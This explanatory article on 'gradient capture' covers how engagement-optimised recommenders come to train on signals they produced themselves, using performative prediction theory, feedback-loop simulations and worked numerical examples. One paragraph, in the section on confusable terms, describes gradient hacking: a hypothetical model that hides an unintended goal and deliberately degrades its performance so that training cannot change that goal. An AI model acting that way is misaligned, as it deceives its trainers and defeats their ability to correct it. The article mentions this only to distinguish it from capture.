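# Gradient capture in engagement-optimised platforms

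## What does it mean for a platform to optimise its own influence?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as videos on TikTok and YouTube, posts on Facebook and X, and suggestions in online shops. Most large social media platforms tune theirs to raise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits, and the system learns what to show next from that same record. But people can react only to what they are shown, and their reactions depend partly on where and how often it appears. The record therefore mixes what people like with what the system showed them.

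Performativity is the causal effect of a prediction on the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a video feed as an example. A model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic forecast can instead make itself less accurate, since drivers who read that a road is clear may fill it.

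Gradient capture, or capture for short, is the condition in which the signal that the platform optimises depends more on the system's own outputs than on anything outside it. The gradient is the direction in which a training step moves a model's parameters to improve its score. Training computes that direction from the recorded signal, so if the system's earlier outputs account for most of the signal, each update pushes the model further towards wherever those outputs were already leading. Gradient capture is not an established term, and no field has an agreed test for the condition. Researchers who work on parts of the problem instead use the terms performative prediction, feedback loops and induced preference change.

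### Once round the loop

A feed starts with far more material than a platform could rank carefully, so a quick first pass narrows the pool. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, where this pass reduces billions of videos to several million candidates. Facebook keeps far fewer at this stage, with a lightweight model picking roughly 10 to 100 reels for each user, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*.

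Heavier models then predict what this user would do with each candidate, such as how long they would watch and whether they would like or share it. On the Chinese platform, each video's score is a weighted sum of these predictions, with weights that follow the company's business goals. The platform sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. Each one fills the screen and starts playing at once, and the user either keeps watching or swipes. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches some 120 of them for five seconds or more, and spends 1.8 hours in the app. The platform logs the user's reactions and uses them to update the models that produce the next feed.

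Companies optimise for engagement because it gives them quick feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a goal such as advertising revenue or long-term satisfaction does not indicate which post to show a particular person at a particular moment, whereas every post in a feed draws an immediate reaction of some kind.

One video's path through the loop is unusually well documented because the platform that Luo and colleagues studied ran an experiment on it. In spring 2022, the company had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Such clips might ordinarily score too low to be shown. From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small constant to the clips' scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. This was sometimes enough to put a clip in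 the feed in place of another video. The boost ended for each user after one reminder had appeared.

Reminders reached 18.5% of the boosted group and 2.3% of the control group. The boosted group then spent 14.75% more time in the app at night than the control group, the reverse of what the celebrities had asked for. In the eighth week after the campaign, long after the boost had ended, night use was still 3.6% higher.

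Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to the last stage of the loop. In their account, viewers reacted well to the celebrity clips, the reactions entered the training data, and the updated system served more material of a related kind. They did not observe the update but infer it from the make-up of the feeds. Over the following eight weeks, for example, games took a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the boosted group, and books a 2.4% smaller share. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%, and the shares alone would also fit the simpler explanation that people who had begun staying up later saw the mix of videos that late-night users see. The random assignment does establish that changing at most one video per person altered behaviour for weeks, and the platform logged all of that behaviour.

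### Five routes from output to signal

A platform's outputs can enter its engagement signal in at least five ways, and several usually operate together. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) sorts such loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. The paper also simulates them on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users and a single video, which one group of users likes more than the other. The simulations help isolate individual mechanisms, but their numbers follow from the assumptions and don't measure real platforms.

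A platform can collect reactions only to the content it shows, just as a lender can observe repayment only by the people it lent to. When Pagan and colleagues let their platform record a reaction only after recommending the video, the model soon predicted the keen group's behaviour well but kept misjudging the other group for much longer, because the platform seldom showed them the video and so collected little evidence about them. Luo and colleagues think something similar happened before the sleep campaign. In their account, the feed had shown too few celebrity clips to people who would have enjoyed them, and so had collected too little data to reveal that they would.

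People click more on items in prominent positions, whatever the items' merits. If someone engages with the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, the pattern reflects both their taste and their habit of looking at the top of the page. *Nudging Neural Click Prediction Models to Pay Attention to Position* describes what happens when a model does not separate the two. If a good item does badly because it was low on the page, the model treats the result as evidence about the item, which wrongly seems to confirm the earlier decision not to promote it. Pagan and colleagues simulate the effect by assuming that a recommendation raises the chance of a click by 20% and that withholding one lowers it by the same amount. After retraining, the model predicted clicks correctly, but as estimates of interest on a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were about 0.2 too high for the keen group and 0.2 too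 low for the other group. Prominence can also affect a model's inputs. Meta's signals for predicting how long someone will watch a reel include how many times other people have viewed it and how many times they have watched it to the end, and earlier rankings helped to produce both counts.

Repeated exposure can change tastes and habits. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical paper from Facebook, considers a user whose feed converges on objectionable videos and who ends up seeking them out and liking them. By then the clicks reflect a sincere preference that the feed helped to create. A shorter-lived effect appears in a toy model by Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*. A user has an attention span *x*, the recommender shows a video of quality *y*, and watch time is the product *xy*. After each video, the attention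 span becomes 0.5*x* + *y*, so it halves at each step and good videos replenish it. With a steady supply of videos of quality 1, attention settles at 2 and every video gets a watch time of 2. If the recommender then shows one video of quality 0, attention drops to 1. The log records a watch time of 1 for the next video of quality 1, instead of 2, because of the video before it.

Users also leave platforms. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users who did not receive the recommended video quit, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. The group less interested in the video shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. Average interest in the video rose among the remaining users, although nobody had changed their mind about it. The rule for newcomers caused much of that decline, but even without such a rule, departures can remove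 evidence of the problem that caused them. Pagan and colleagues mention voice assistants that understood non-native speakers poorly. Once those speakers stop using the product, the training data come only from native speakers and no longer reflect the problem.

Finally, creators adapt what they make. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site, so the company switched to watch time. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that TikTok's weight on whether viewers finish a video may explain why clips under 15 seconds still dominated after the length limit was lifted. It adds that politicians in the United States became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. In each case, the available content shifted towards what the recommender rewarded. Dean and colleagues point out that common recommender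 designs don't account for this shift, because they represent both the available content and viewers' tastes as fixed quantities to estimate.

Capture can therefore happen without anyone's tastes changing. Missing data and prominence can fill a signal with the platform's own choices while all its users remain as they were when they arrived. A platform can also gain engagement through changed tastes and departures. This is shaping, which means altering its users or which of them stay. Ordinary personalisation works by matching, which means showing people items that suit them as they already are.

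### Bad proxies, welcome influence and gradient hacking

Critics of engagement ranking often have a different fault in mind. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Someone may watch footage of a car crash to the end out of curiosity and later wish they hadn't. The watch time is a poor guide to that person's welfare, but the platform did not create the curiosity behind it. The two faults need different repairs. YouTube chose a better proxy when it replaced clicks with watch time, but watch time also depends on what the site shows. Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would have this dependence. A feed that had spent a year teaching someone to enjoy chess videos would get high and honest satisfaction scores, but it would have produced much of the satisfaction it was measuring.

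That viewer may well be grateful for the chess. Influence can be strong and welcome, and sometimes it is the purpose of a prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that flags patients who are likely to be readmitted. Staff follow those patients up, and some stay well as a result, which makes the prediction wrong. Fybish and Susnjak also report a disagreement over whether such performativity is potentially good or something modellers should counteract. Khosrowi, from whom they take the distinction, finds neither view satisfactory, because the first may let values shape a model in ways that undermine its credibility and the second may throw away real benefits. Capture is a narrower claim, about where a signal comes from. A captured platform loses information, because its engineers can see watch time rise but have little idea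 whether they have discovered people's tastes or shaped them. Strong influence is not capture if its effects never return to the data that the system optimises, because there is then no loop to dominate.

The name is also easy to confuse with gradient hacking, an idea from AI safety research. The Alignment Forum post *Gradient hacking* uses that term for a model that has acquired a goal its trainers did not intend, hides this, and deliberately acts to keep training from changing the goal. For instance, the model might fail badly whenever its goal shifts, so that any change to the goal lowers its score and training avoids changing it. The post describes this as a possibility, and it would require a model capable of deception. Gradient capture can result from a program that simply counts clicks and promotes whatever has the most, and the effect works through the people who click.

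### What counts as outside

The definition of capture depends on what counts as "outside". Three things plausibly count. People bring tastes they formed elsewhere, such as at home, at school or from other media. Items differ in quality, so some repair videos help a viewer fix a tap and others don't. And events in the world, such as an election or a cup final, send people looking for news however a feed ranks it. Fybish and Susnjak draw a similar line for predictive models, between exogenous changes in the data, which have causes independent of the model, and endogenous changes, which result from its deployment. For example, an ageing population is an exogenous cause of change in a hospital's data, while a triage system that affects when patients arrive is an endogenous one.

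On a feed, it is harder to separate the platform's own influence from external causes. Someone may come to TikTok with a taste for cooking videos that owes a good deal to YouTube's recommender. That taste would be external to TikTok's system but hardly independent of recommenders in general. The quality of a video also partly reflects what earlier rankings rewarded its maker for producing. Simulations can make the separation by assumption. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), for example, gives each user a separate scoring function for choices made without a suggestion from the system. Real logs can distinguish a search from a click on a recommendation, but they cannot show whether last month's recommendations prompted the search.

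How much influence a feed appears to have also depends on whether it is compared with a chronological feed, a random one or no feed at all. It also depends on whether a user's "own" tastes are those they had on the day they joined or those they have now. Researchers disagree about which baseline is right, and the same platform can count as captured under one baseline but not under another.

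## How can the platform's influence be separated from the rest of its objective?

Whichever baseline researchers choose, measuring a platform's influence means comparing the data it has with the data it would have had under a different system. The theory of performative prediction provides a notation for this comparison and two ways to divide a model's performance into a part that comes from fitting the data and a part that comes from changing them. Both divisions suit models that make predictions, but on a platform that simply maximises engagement, neither separates matching users' preferences from shaping them, so a finer division is necessary.

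### Data that depend on the model

A recommender model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as *θ* (theta). Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from the same source whatever values the parameters take. Performative prediction drops that assumption. It introduces a function called the distribution map, D(*θ*), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters *θ*. For a video feed, D(*θ*) would describe how often each combination of viewer, video and watch time appears in the logs while that model chooses the videos.

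Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who introduced the map in 2020 with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, interpret it causally: D(*θ*) is the data that would result if the company set its parameters to *θ*. Logs from a time when the parameters happened to be *θ* may look different, for instance because they date from a school holiday. In its basic form, the map has no memory, so a given model produces the same data regardless of what ran before it.

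The map also applies only once people have finished reacting to the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this may take hours for drivers following a navigation app and years for people learning how a bank decides on loans. They know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models. Researchers generally assume a formula instead, as in the worked example later in this section.

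The loss, ℓ(*z*; *θ*), measures how badly the model does on a single record *z*, for example by squaring the gap between predicted and actual watch time. Risk(*θ*, D) is the average loss of the model *θ* over the data D. Performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters appear twice on the right-hand side, so a company can reduce the risk in two ways. It can find a model that fits the data better, or one that produces data easier to fit.

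### Learning and steering

Suppose that a platform is running a model *φ* (phi) and considers replacing it with *θ*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the performative risk of the new model as a sum:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's average loss on today's data, which the company can calculate from its existing records. Reducing this term is learning. The term in square brackets is the change in loss caused by the new data the model produces, and reducing it is steering. The equation is true of any model because it adds and subtracts the same quantity, Risk(*θ*, D(*φ*)). It is useful because the company cannot calculate the second term until it has deployed the new model or built a theory of how people will respond.

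The 2020 paper gives the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Using convenient numbers, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% then matches the true chance exactly, with an average squared error of 0.1875. On the existing data, a forecast of 80% would have a higher error of 0.19. But publishing it raises the true chance to 76%, which lowers its error to 0.184. The 80% forecast is four points too high, but its average error is lower than the 75% forecast's because the coin has become more predictable.

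*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives two examples of steering on a video platform. The company could reward creators for making similar videos each time, which would make their audiences easier to predict, or it could recommend addictive videos to increase viewing. The paper likens a platform that learns without steering to a price taker, a firm too small to affect the market price. A platform that can steer is more like a price maker.

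### Splitting the gradient

Most models improve through many small updates, so the same distinction is useful for the gradient that guides each one. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write L(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) for the average loss of a model with parameters *θ*₁ on data produced by a model with parameters *θ*₂. In reality the two are the same model, but separate labels make it possible to vary one at a time:

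∇L = ∇₁L + ∇₂L

The gradient (∇) of the average loss L has two parts. The first, ∇₁L, is the change in loss as the model's parameters change while the data stay fixed. The second, ∇₂L, is the change that comes from the data responding to the model. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) treats each record as an original record that the model has moved. The second part then combines how far a change in the model moves the record with how much that movement affects the loss.

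The two parts of the gradient can point in opposite directions. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a seller who sets profit margins. Suppose that a shop makes a profit of £6 on each item, sells 40 a day, and sells 10 fewer for every £1 it adds to the price. The first part of the gradient, which holds sales at 40, is a gain of £40 for each £1 added. The second part is a loss of £60, from 10 missing sales at £6 each. A shop that ignores the second part raises its price when it should cut it.

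Estimating the first part requires only an average over current records, and ordinary retraining follows only that part. Estimating the second part requires information about models other than the current one. Izzo and colleagues infer it from earlier deployments, which must number at least as many as the model's parameters. Hamaguchi and colleagues deploy two slightly altered models for every parameter at every step. Both methods would be impractical for all the parameters of a large recommender, but a company could use either for a few settings, such as the weights in its ranking formula.

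### Why engagement defeats this split

Suppose a platform's loss is minus the engagement it records, so that the loss is −1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A logged click scores −1 whatever the model's parameters are, so changing *θ*₁ in L(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) has no effect and the first part of the gradient is zero. Every gain in engagement comes through the second part. The shop did not have this problem, because its price enters the profit calculation directly.

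Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, when they studied forecasts of whether people will cooperate on something that benefits a whole group. They wanted to improve those people's welfare as well as the accuracy of the forecasts. Welfare depends only on what people do, so the forecaster's parameters can affect it only through D(*θ*).

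On this accounting, even ordinary personalisation counts as steering. If a platform learns that someone loves cooking and replaces their football clips with recipes, it will log more clicks. The log changes because it now contains reactions to recipes, even though the person is the same. A platform that slowly made that person unable to put their phone down would also log more clicks, and both gains would go into the same term.

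The problem is less serious for the models within a feed that predict likes or watch time, because a model's prediction error depends directly on its parameters. The problem returns when a company compares whole ranking systems by how much engagement each produces. Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering extends to objectives other than accuracy, with learning defined as optimisation on historical data. For engagement, the company must still choose which part of history to keep fixed. If it keeps the log fixed, there is nothing to optimise. If it keeps fixed how each user would react to each item, it can work out what the same users would do with a different feed.

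### Matching and shaping as two slopes

The split in this subsection takes the latter route. It is this reference's own, although it has close relatives in the literature. Three quantities are needed:

- *p*(*s*; *θ*) is the share of users in state *s* once they have adjusted to the recommender *θ*. A state covers everything that affects how a user reacts, such as tastes and habits, and one of the states is having left the platform.
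- *π*(*i* | *s*; *θ*) is the probability that the recommender shows item *i* to a user in state *s*.
- *r*(*s*, *i*) is the engagement to expect when a user in state *s* sees item *i*.

Average engagement is the product of the three, summed over all states and items:

E(θ) = Σ p(s; θ) × π(i | s; θ) × r(s, i)

A change in the recommender affects both the users' states and what they see. The product rule of calculus therefore gives two terms:

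dE/dθ = Σ p × (dπ/dθ) × r + Σ (dp/dθ) × π × r

The first sum, the matching term, measures what the platform gains by showing the same people different items while every user's state is held fixed. The second, the shaping term, measures what the platform gains because users change or leave while the rule for choosing items is held fixed.

The formula leaves out creators. If they adapt their videos to the recommender, *r* also depends on *θ*, which adds a third term. The formula also uses true engagement, whereas a company works with estimates that missing data and prominence can distort.

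The formula counts people who have left as zero engagement, so losing them reduces the total. An average over active users can rise when people leave, as average interest did in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) prove a similar result for a model that a company trains once and never updates. They assume that groups who receive accurate predictions grow and that the others shrink. Average accuracy then ends up at least as high as it began, even though the model has not improved, and only the best-served group remains in the long run.

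*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) also judges a feed by users it has not influenced. It scores the items a user picks under one recommender against the preferences the same user would have developed under a different, "safe" one. The policy gradient theorem comes close to the split but serves another purpose. It is a result in reinforcement learning, where software learns from the long-run consequences of its actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the theorem gives the full slope of long-run reward without requiring a calculation of how the distribution of states responds. An algorithm can therefore pursue both terms together without separating them.

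### A feed with two topics

Suppose a platform shows everyone the same mixture of two topics, A and B, where B makes up a share *t* of the feed. Some users are B-fans, who click on B 30% of the time and on A 10%. The other users click on B 10% of the time and on A 20%. Exposure to B creates B-fans, so once users have adjusted, the share of B-fans is *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*t*. This share is 10% when the feed contains no B and 90% when it contains only B. These numbers are invented, and a real platform would have to estimate them.

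The average number of clicks per item is:

E = q × (0.10 + 0.20t) + (1 − q) × (0.20 − 0.10t)

The matching slope measures the effect of increasing *t* while *q* stays fixed. Each fan's probability of clicking rises at a rate of 0.20, and each other user's falls at a rate of 0.10. The matching slope is therefore 0.20*q* − 0.10(1 − *q*), or 0.30*q* − 0.10. With an even feed, half the users are fans and the slope is +0.05.

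The shaping slope measures how clicks change with *t* when the feed stays fixed and only the users change. With an even feed, a fan clicks on 20% of items and anyone else on 15%, so each new fan adds 0.05 clicks per item. The share of fans rises by 0.8 for each unit of *t*, so the shaping slope is 0.05 × 0.8, or +0.04. The two slopes add up to +0.09.

| Share of B in the feed | B-fans among users | Clicks per item | Matching slope | Shaping slope |
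|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.190 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.168 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.175 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.213 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.280 | +0.17 | +0.16 |

When the feed contained no B, only 10% of users were fans, so the matching slope was 0.30 × 0.1 − 0.10, or −0.07, and more B meant fewer clicks. If the company then ran an even feed for a while, perhaps to promote B, and trained a recommender only after its users had adjusted, the recommender would learn that more B meant more clicks. That would be true of the present users, and nothing in the recommender's objective would refer to changing anyone. But the slope would have changed sign because of what the platform showed earlier.

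Personalisation does not remove the incentive to shape users' preferences. If the platform could identify the fans perfectly, it would show them only B and everyone else only A, for an average of 0.30*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) clicks. The matching term would then offer no further gain. But fans of B would still click more than fans of A, so the platform could increase engagement by converting people to B.

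### Active and passive capture

The example distinguishes two senses of capture. In active capture, the learner follows the shaping term, so its updates favour feeds that turn users into people who engage more. In passive capture, the learner follows only the matching term but measures it on users whom earlier feeds have shaped.

For a learner that followed the full slope at an even feed, shaping would account for 0.04 of the 0.09 slope, a little under half. Whether a platform can be captured this way depends on its algorithm, particularly on whether the algorithm is rewarded for users' later behaviour.

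Passive capture requires no such credit. At an even feed, the matching slope of +0.05 is the sum of −0.07 from the users as they were before seeing any B and +0.12 from how they have changed since. The platform's past influence is larger than the outside contribution and has the opposite sign. By the definition of capture, this signal is captured, even though the learner's only objective is to give people what they like. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) notes that many recommendation algorithms work on the assumption that people's preferences do not change with what they see. Such algorithms may do no deliberate shaping, and they are the obvious candidates for passive capture.

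That conclusion reverses if the baseline is users who have adjusted to an even feed rather than users who have adjusted to a feed without B. The matching slope at *t* = 0.5 is then entirely "outside", and there is no capture.

The same choice affects how much of a large gain counts as shaping. Moving from a feed of all A to one of all B eventually raises clicks from 0.19 to 0.28 per item. The original users would have clicked on only 0.12 per item of an all-B feed, so by their tastes, matching changed clicks by −0.07 and shaping by +0.16. The final users would have clicked on only 0.11 per item of the old feed, so by their tastes, matching changed clicks by +0.17 and shaping by −0.08. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to the total gain of 0.09. A claim that some percentage of a platform's growth came from shaping is therefore incomplete if it leaves out whose tastes are the standard.

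### Two end states

Suppose the learner follows only the matching slope and users adjust fully after each small change. The slope is zero when a third of the users are fans, which happens when B makes up about 29% of the feed. Below that point, every update removes some B and the number of fans falls, so the slope favours removing B more strongly. Above it, every update adds B and creates more fans. The feed ends up either all A or all B, depending on where it starts. For example, a feed that starts with 25% B ends up all A, and one that starts with 35% B ends up all B.

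The company gets 0.28 clicks per item at the all-B end and only 0.19 at the all-A end. But at the all-A end, adding B reduces clicks, both for present users and after they adjust, so a learner there would not move towards B. Following the full slope, which includes shaping as well as matching, does not solve this, since it only moves the tipping point to about 31% B. At 30% B, a learner following the matching slope alone would drift towards the more profitable end, while one following the full slope would drift away from it.

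How quickly users adjust can matter as well. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. Similarly, suppose the share of fans moves a tenth of the way towards its long-run level each week, and a company launches an even feed to an audience with 10% fans. With the same users and the same algorithm, the outcome depends on when training starts. If the company starts at once, it measures a slope of −0.07 and begins to cut B. If it first leaves the feed unchanged for nine weeks, just over a third of users are fans by then, so the slope is positive and training moves the feed towards showing only B.

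The two end states come from the invented numbers, but models with quite different assumptions produce similar patterns. One of Saig and Rosenfeld's cases has two stable outcomes, each with only one of two groups remaining, and an unstable mixture in between. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a feed that always recommends content in line with a user's current opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with slightly more initial interest move towards 1 and the others towards 0. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), a strong enough initial opinion leads to only one outcome, whereas a user nearer the middle can end up on either side. These models are all theoretical, so they show that a feedback loop can have this form, but not how often real feeds do.

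Accurate predictions are no evidence that a system has reached the better outcome. Góis and colleagues consider three people who all trust a forecast and each decide whether to contribute to a shared goal. A forecast that enough people will contribute can prove perfectly accurate, and the group then succeeds, but a forecast that nobody will contribute is just as accurate, and everyone fails.

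## When does the loop take over the signal?

When a company retrains a model on data that the model helped to produce, the process may settle, swing back and forth, or run to an extreme, as the two-topic feed did. Even settling can be unsafe, because a loop can settle at a point where it generates most of the engagement itself.

### Where retraining comes to rest

A stable point is a model that looks optimal on the data its own deployment produces. If a company deploys such a model, collects fresh data and retrains, it gets the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. A company can use data it already has to check whether its model is stable, but not whether another model would do better once deployed.

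In the 1950s, economists asked whether a forecast could still be right after its publication had changed people's behaviour. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections. They found that at least one forecast will come true if the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. Simon's argument can be drawn as a square, with the forecast (from 0 to 1) along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal, and an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch it somewhere.

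If outcomes jump as the forecast changes, there may be no crossing, meaning no forecast that matches the outcome it produces. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors gave an example in their 2020 paper, in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A model retrained on these outcomes alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A video that bored people as soon as a feed promoted it would cause similar swings. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act only when a prediction passes a threshold. A feed with a limited number of places has such a threshold, since a slightly lower score can remove a video altogether.

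### The retraining theorem

The 2020 paper also proved when retraining converges. The theorem uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, *ε* (epsilon), limits how far the data move when the model changes. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that records must move to turn one set into the other by the cheapest route. It can be at most *ε* times the distance between the two models' parameters.
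- Strong convexity, *γ* (gamma), is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A high value means that the best model is clearly better than its neighbours.
- Smoothness, *β* (beta), limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when a record or a parameter changes.

If *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by *εβ*/*γ* or less.

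Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most *ε*, which shifts the gradient by at most *βε*. Because the loss has a curvature of at least *γ*, the best model then moves by at most *βε*/*γ*. If this ratio is below 1, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the changes shrink toward zero.

Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails. The 2020 paper gives the example of a straight-line loss, which has no curvature. Retraining then jumps forever between the two most extreme models, however weakly the data respond to them.

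The theorem suits a model that predicts watch time and is trained with a squared penalty on its errors. It does not apply when the loss is minus the logged clicks, because that loss has no curvature. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* points out that the theorem also does not cover many real recommenders, including those that use matrix factorisation, a standard way of learning tastes. The theorem assumes unlimited data as well. For full retraining on finite samples, the 2020 paper guarantees only that the model will get close to the stable point, and only if the sensitivity is below half the usual threshold.

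### A loop that settles at 80%

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of viewers who engage with a video is 0.02 plus 0.8 times the share the model predicts. The 0.02 is the share who would engage if the model predicted zero, and the rest comes from the prominence that a higher prediction brings. With a squared penalty, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the threshold is 1. The sensitivity of 0.8 is below that threshold, so retraining converges.

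The first model predicts 0.02. Actual engagement is 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.036, so the retrained model predicts 0.036. The next two models predict 0.049 and 0.059, and the predictions approach 0.10, where 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.10.

The predictions are now right on average, and more retraining doesn't change them. But 0.08 of the 0.10 exists only because the model predicted it, so the system produces 80% of the engagement it records. In general, if engagement is *a* + *b* × prediction, the stable point is *a*/(1 − *b*), and the share of engagement the system produces is *b*. In the table, *a* stays at 0.02 and *b* varies.

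| Response to the prediction (*b*) | Engagement at the stable point | Self-produced share | Retrainings to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 80% | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 95% | 45 |

A loop can therefore be both stable and captured. If capture means that the system produces more than half of the signal, this loop is captured whenever *b* is above 0.5, but it still converges whenever *b* is between 0 and 1. Only at 1 or above would engagement keep growing until it hit a ceiling, such as the whole audience. A company that looked only for instability would miss capture when *b* is between 0.5 and 1.

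The 80% also depends on the baseline, which here is a prediction of zero. Against a baseline that always predicts 0.02, the loop adds 0.064 of the 0.10, or 64%.

### When the stable model is the worst one

In a weak loop, the stable model is close to the best available. The 2020 paper proves that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most a constant times the sensitivity, so the guarantee weakens as the loop gets stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model. This happens when the sensitivity is between half the threshold and the threshold, where retraining still converges.

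Suppose the share of viewers who click on a video is 0.1 + 0.8 × the model's prediction, and the loss is the squared gap between the prediction and each viewer's response (1 for a click, 0 for none). If the model predicts 0, a tenth of viewers click and the average loss is 0.1. Retraining then raises the prediction to 0.1, to 0.18 and eventually to 0.5. At that point half the viewers click, so the prediction is right on average. But the average loss is 0.25, the highest for any prediction from 0 to 1, because individual responses are hardest to predict when the odds are even. Each retraining improves the fit to the latest data but raises the loss once the model is deployed.

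### When capture changes the order

A high self-produced share does not necessarily distort a ranking. If every video had the same *b* of 0.8, the loop would multiply each one's outside appeal by five. The platform would overestimate how much people wanted its videos, but it would still rank them in the right order.

The order can change if some videos gain more from promotion than others. Suppose a repair video gets 0.03 + 0.5 × prediction and a celebrity clip gets 0.02 + 0.8 × prediction, and the first model predicts 0.03 for the repair video and 0.02 for the clip. The repair video leads for two retrainings. After the third, the clip is ahead by 0.059 to 0.056, and eventually the clip settles at 0.10 and the repair video at 0.06. The ranking then favours the clip because it gains more from promotion, even though the repair video has more appeal without it.

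Luck can also change the order. In these examples, raising a prediction always raises engagement by a smaller amount, so the loop can settle at only one point. If engagement rises by more than the prediction over some range, there can be several such points, as with the two-topic feed, and a small early lead may determine where the loop settles. Researchers have modelled users' interests to find out when this could happen.

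### Interests that run to extremes

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item as a number with no upper or lower limit. In the paper's simulations, an interest of 0 gives an even chance of a click, and an interest of 3 gives a chance of about 95%. A click typically raises interest in the item by a small step, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount.

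Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. In weak degeneracy, interest passes every limit at some time but may come back. This happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and of falling when it is below it. In strong degeneracy, interest leaves and does not return. This happens if, in addition, each step has a maximum size and the average push away from the middle does not fade at the extremes. Clicks can satisfy both conditions, because a very interested person clicks almost every time and each click adds to the interest.

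The results assume that the user keeps seeing the item indefinitely. Even a random feed then drives interests to extremes, and the choice of recommender affects only how fast this happens. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps, with 100 items and five shown at each step. One chose at random, one ranked items by the user's true interests, and one picked the items for which interest grew fastest. The other two, Thompson sampling and UCB, learn by balancing known favourites against items the user may or may not like.

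Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its choices to about five items. The one that picked the fastest-growing interests shifted the user's interests the most, followed in order by the one that ranked by true interests, Thompson sampling, UCB and the random feed. More accurate knowledge of the user therefore made the shift worse. Adding small random errors to the true interests also sped up the shift, because they sometimes brought up an item that reinforced itself more strongly. Larger errors slowed it down.

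Adding new items can prevent the runaway. An endless feed drawn from a finite catalogue must show some item infinitely many times, so the catalogue has to grow at least in proportion to the number of recommendations. In the simulation, Thompson sampling needed this rate of growth. The random feed stopped running away at a slower rate, and UCB very nearly stopped at that rate too. The two recommenders with perfect information drove interests to extremes at every rate tested.

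The simulation's negative step sizes suggest a natural limit on the loop. Step sizes range from −0.01 to 0.01, and when an item's step is negative, a click lowers interest in it, as when someone has heard a song too often. Interest in such an item falls back whenever it gets high. Under the simulation's own rule, interest can run to an extreme only for items with positive steps, although the paper says this happens for every item.

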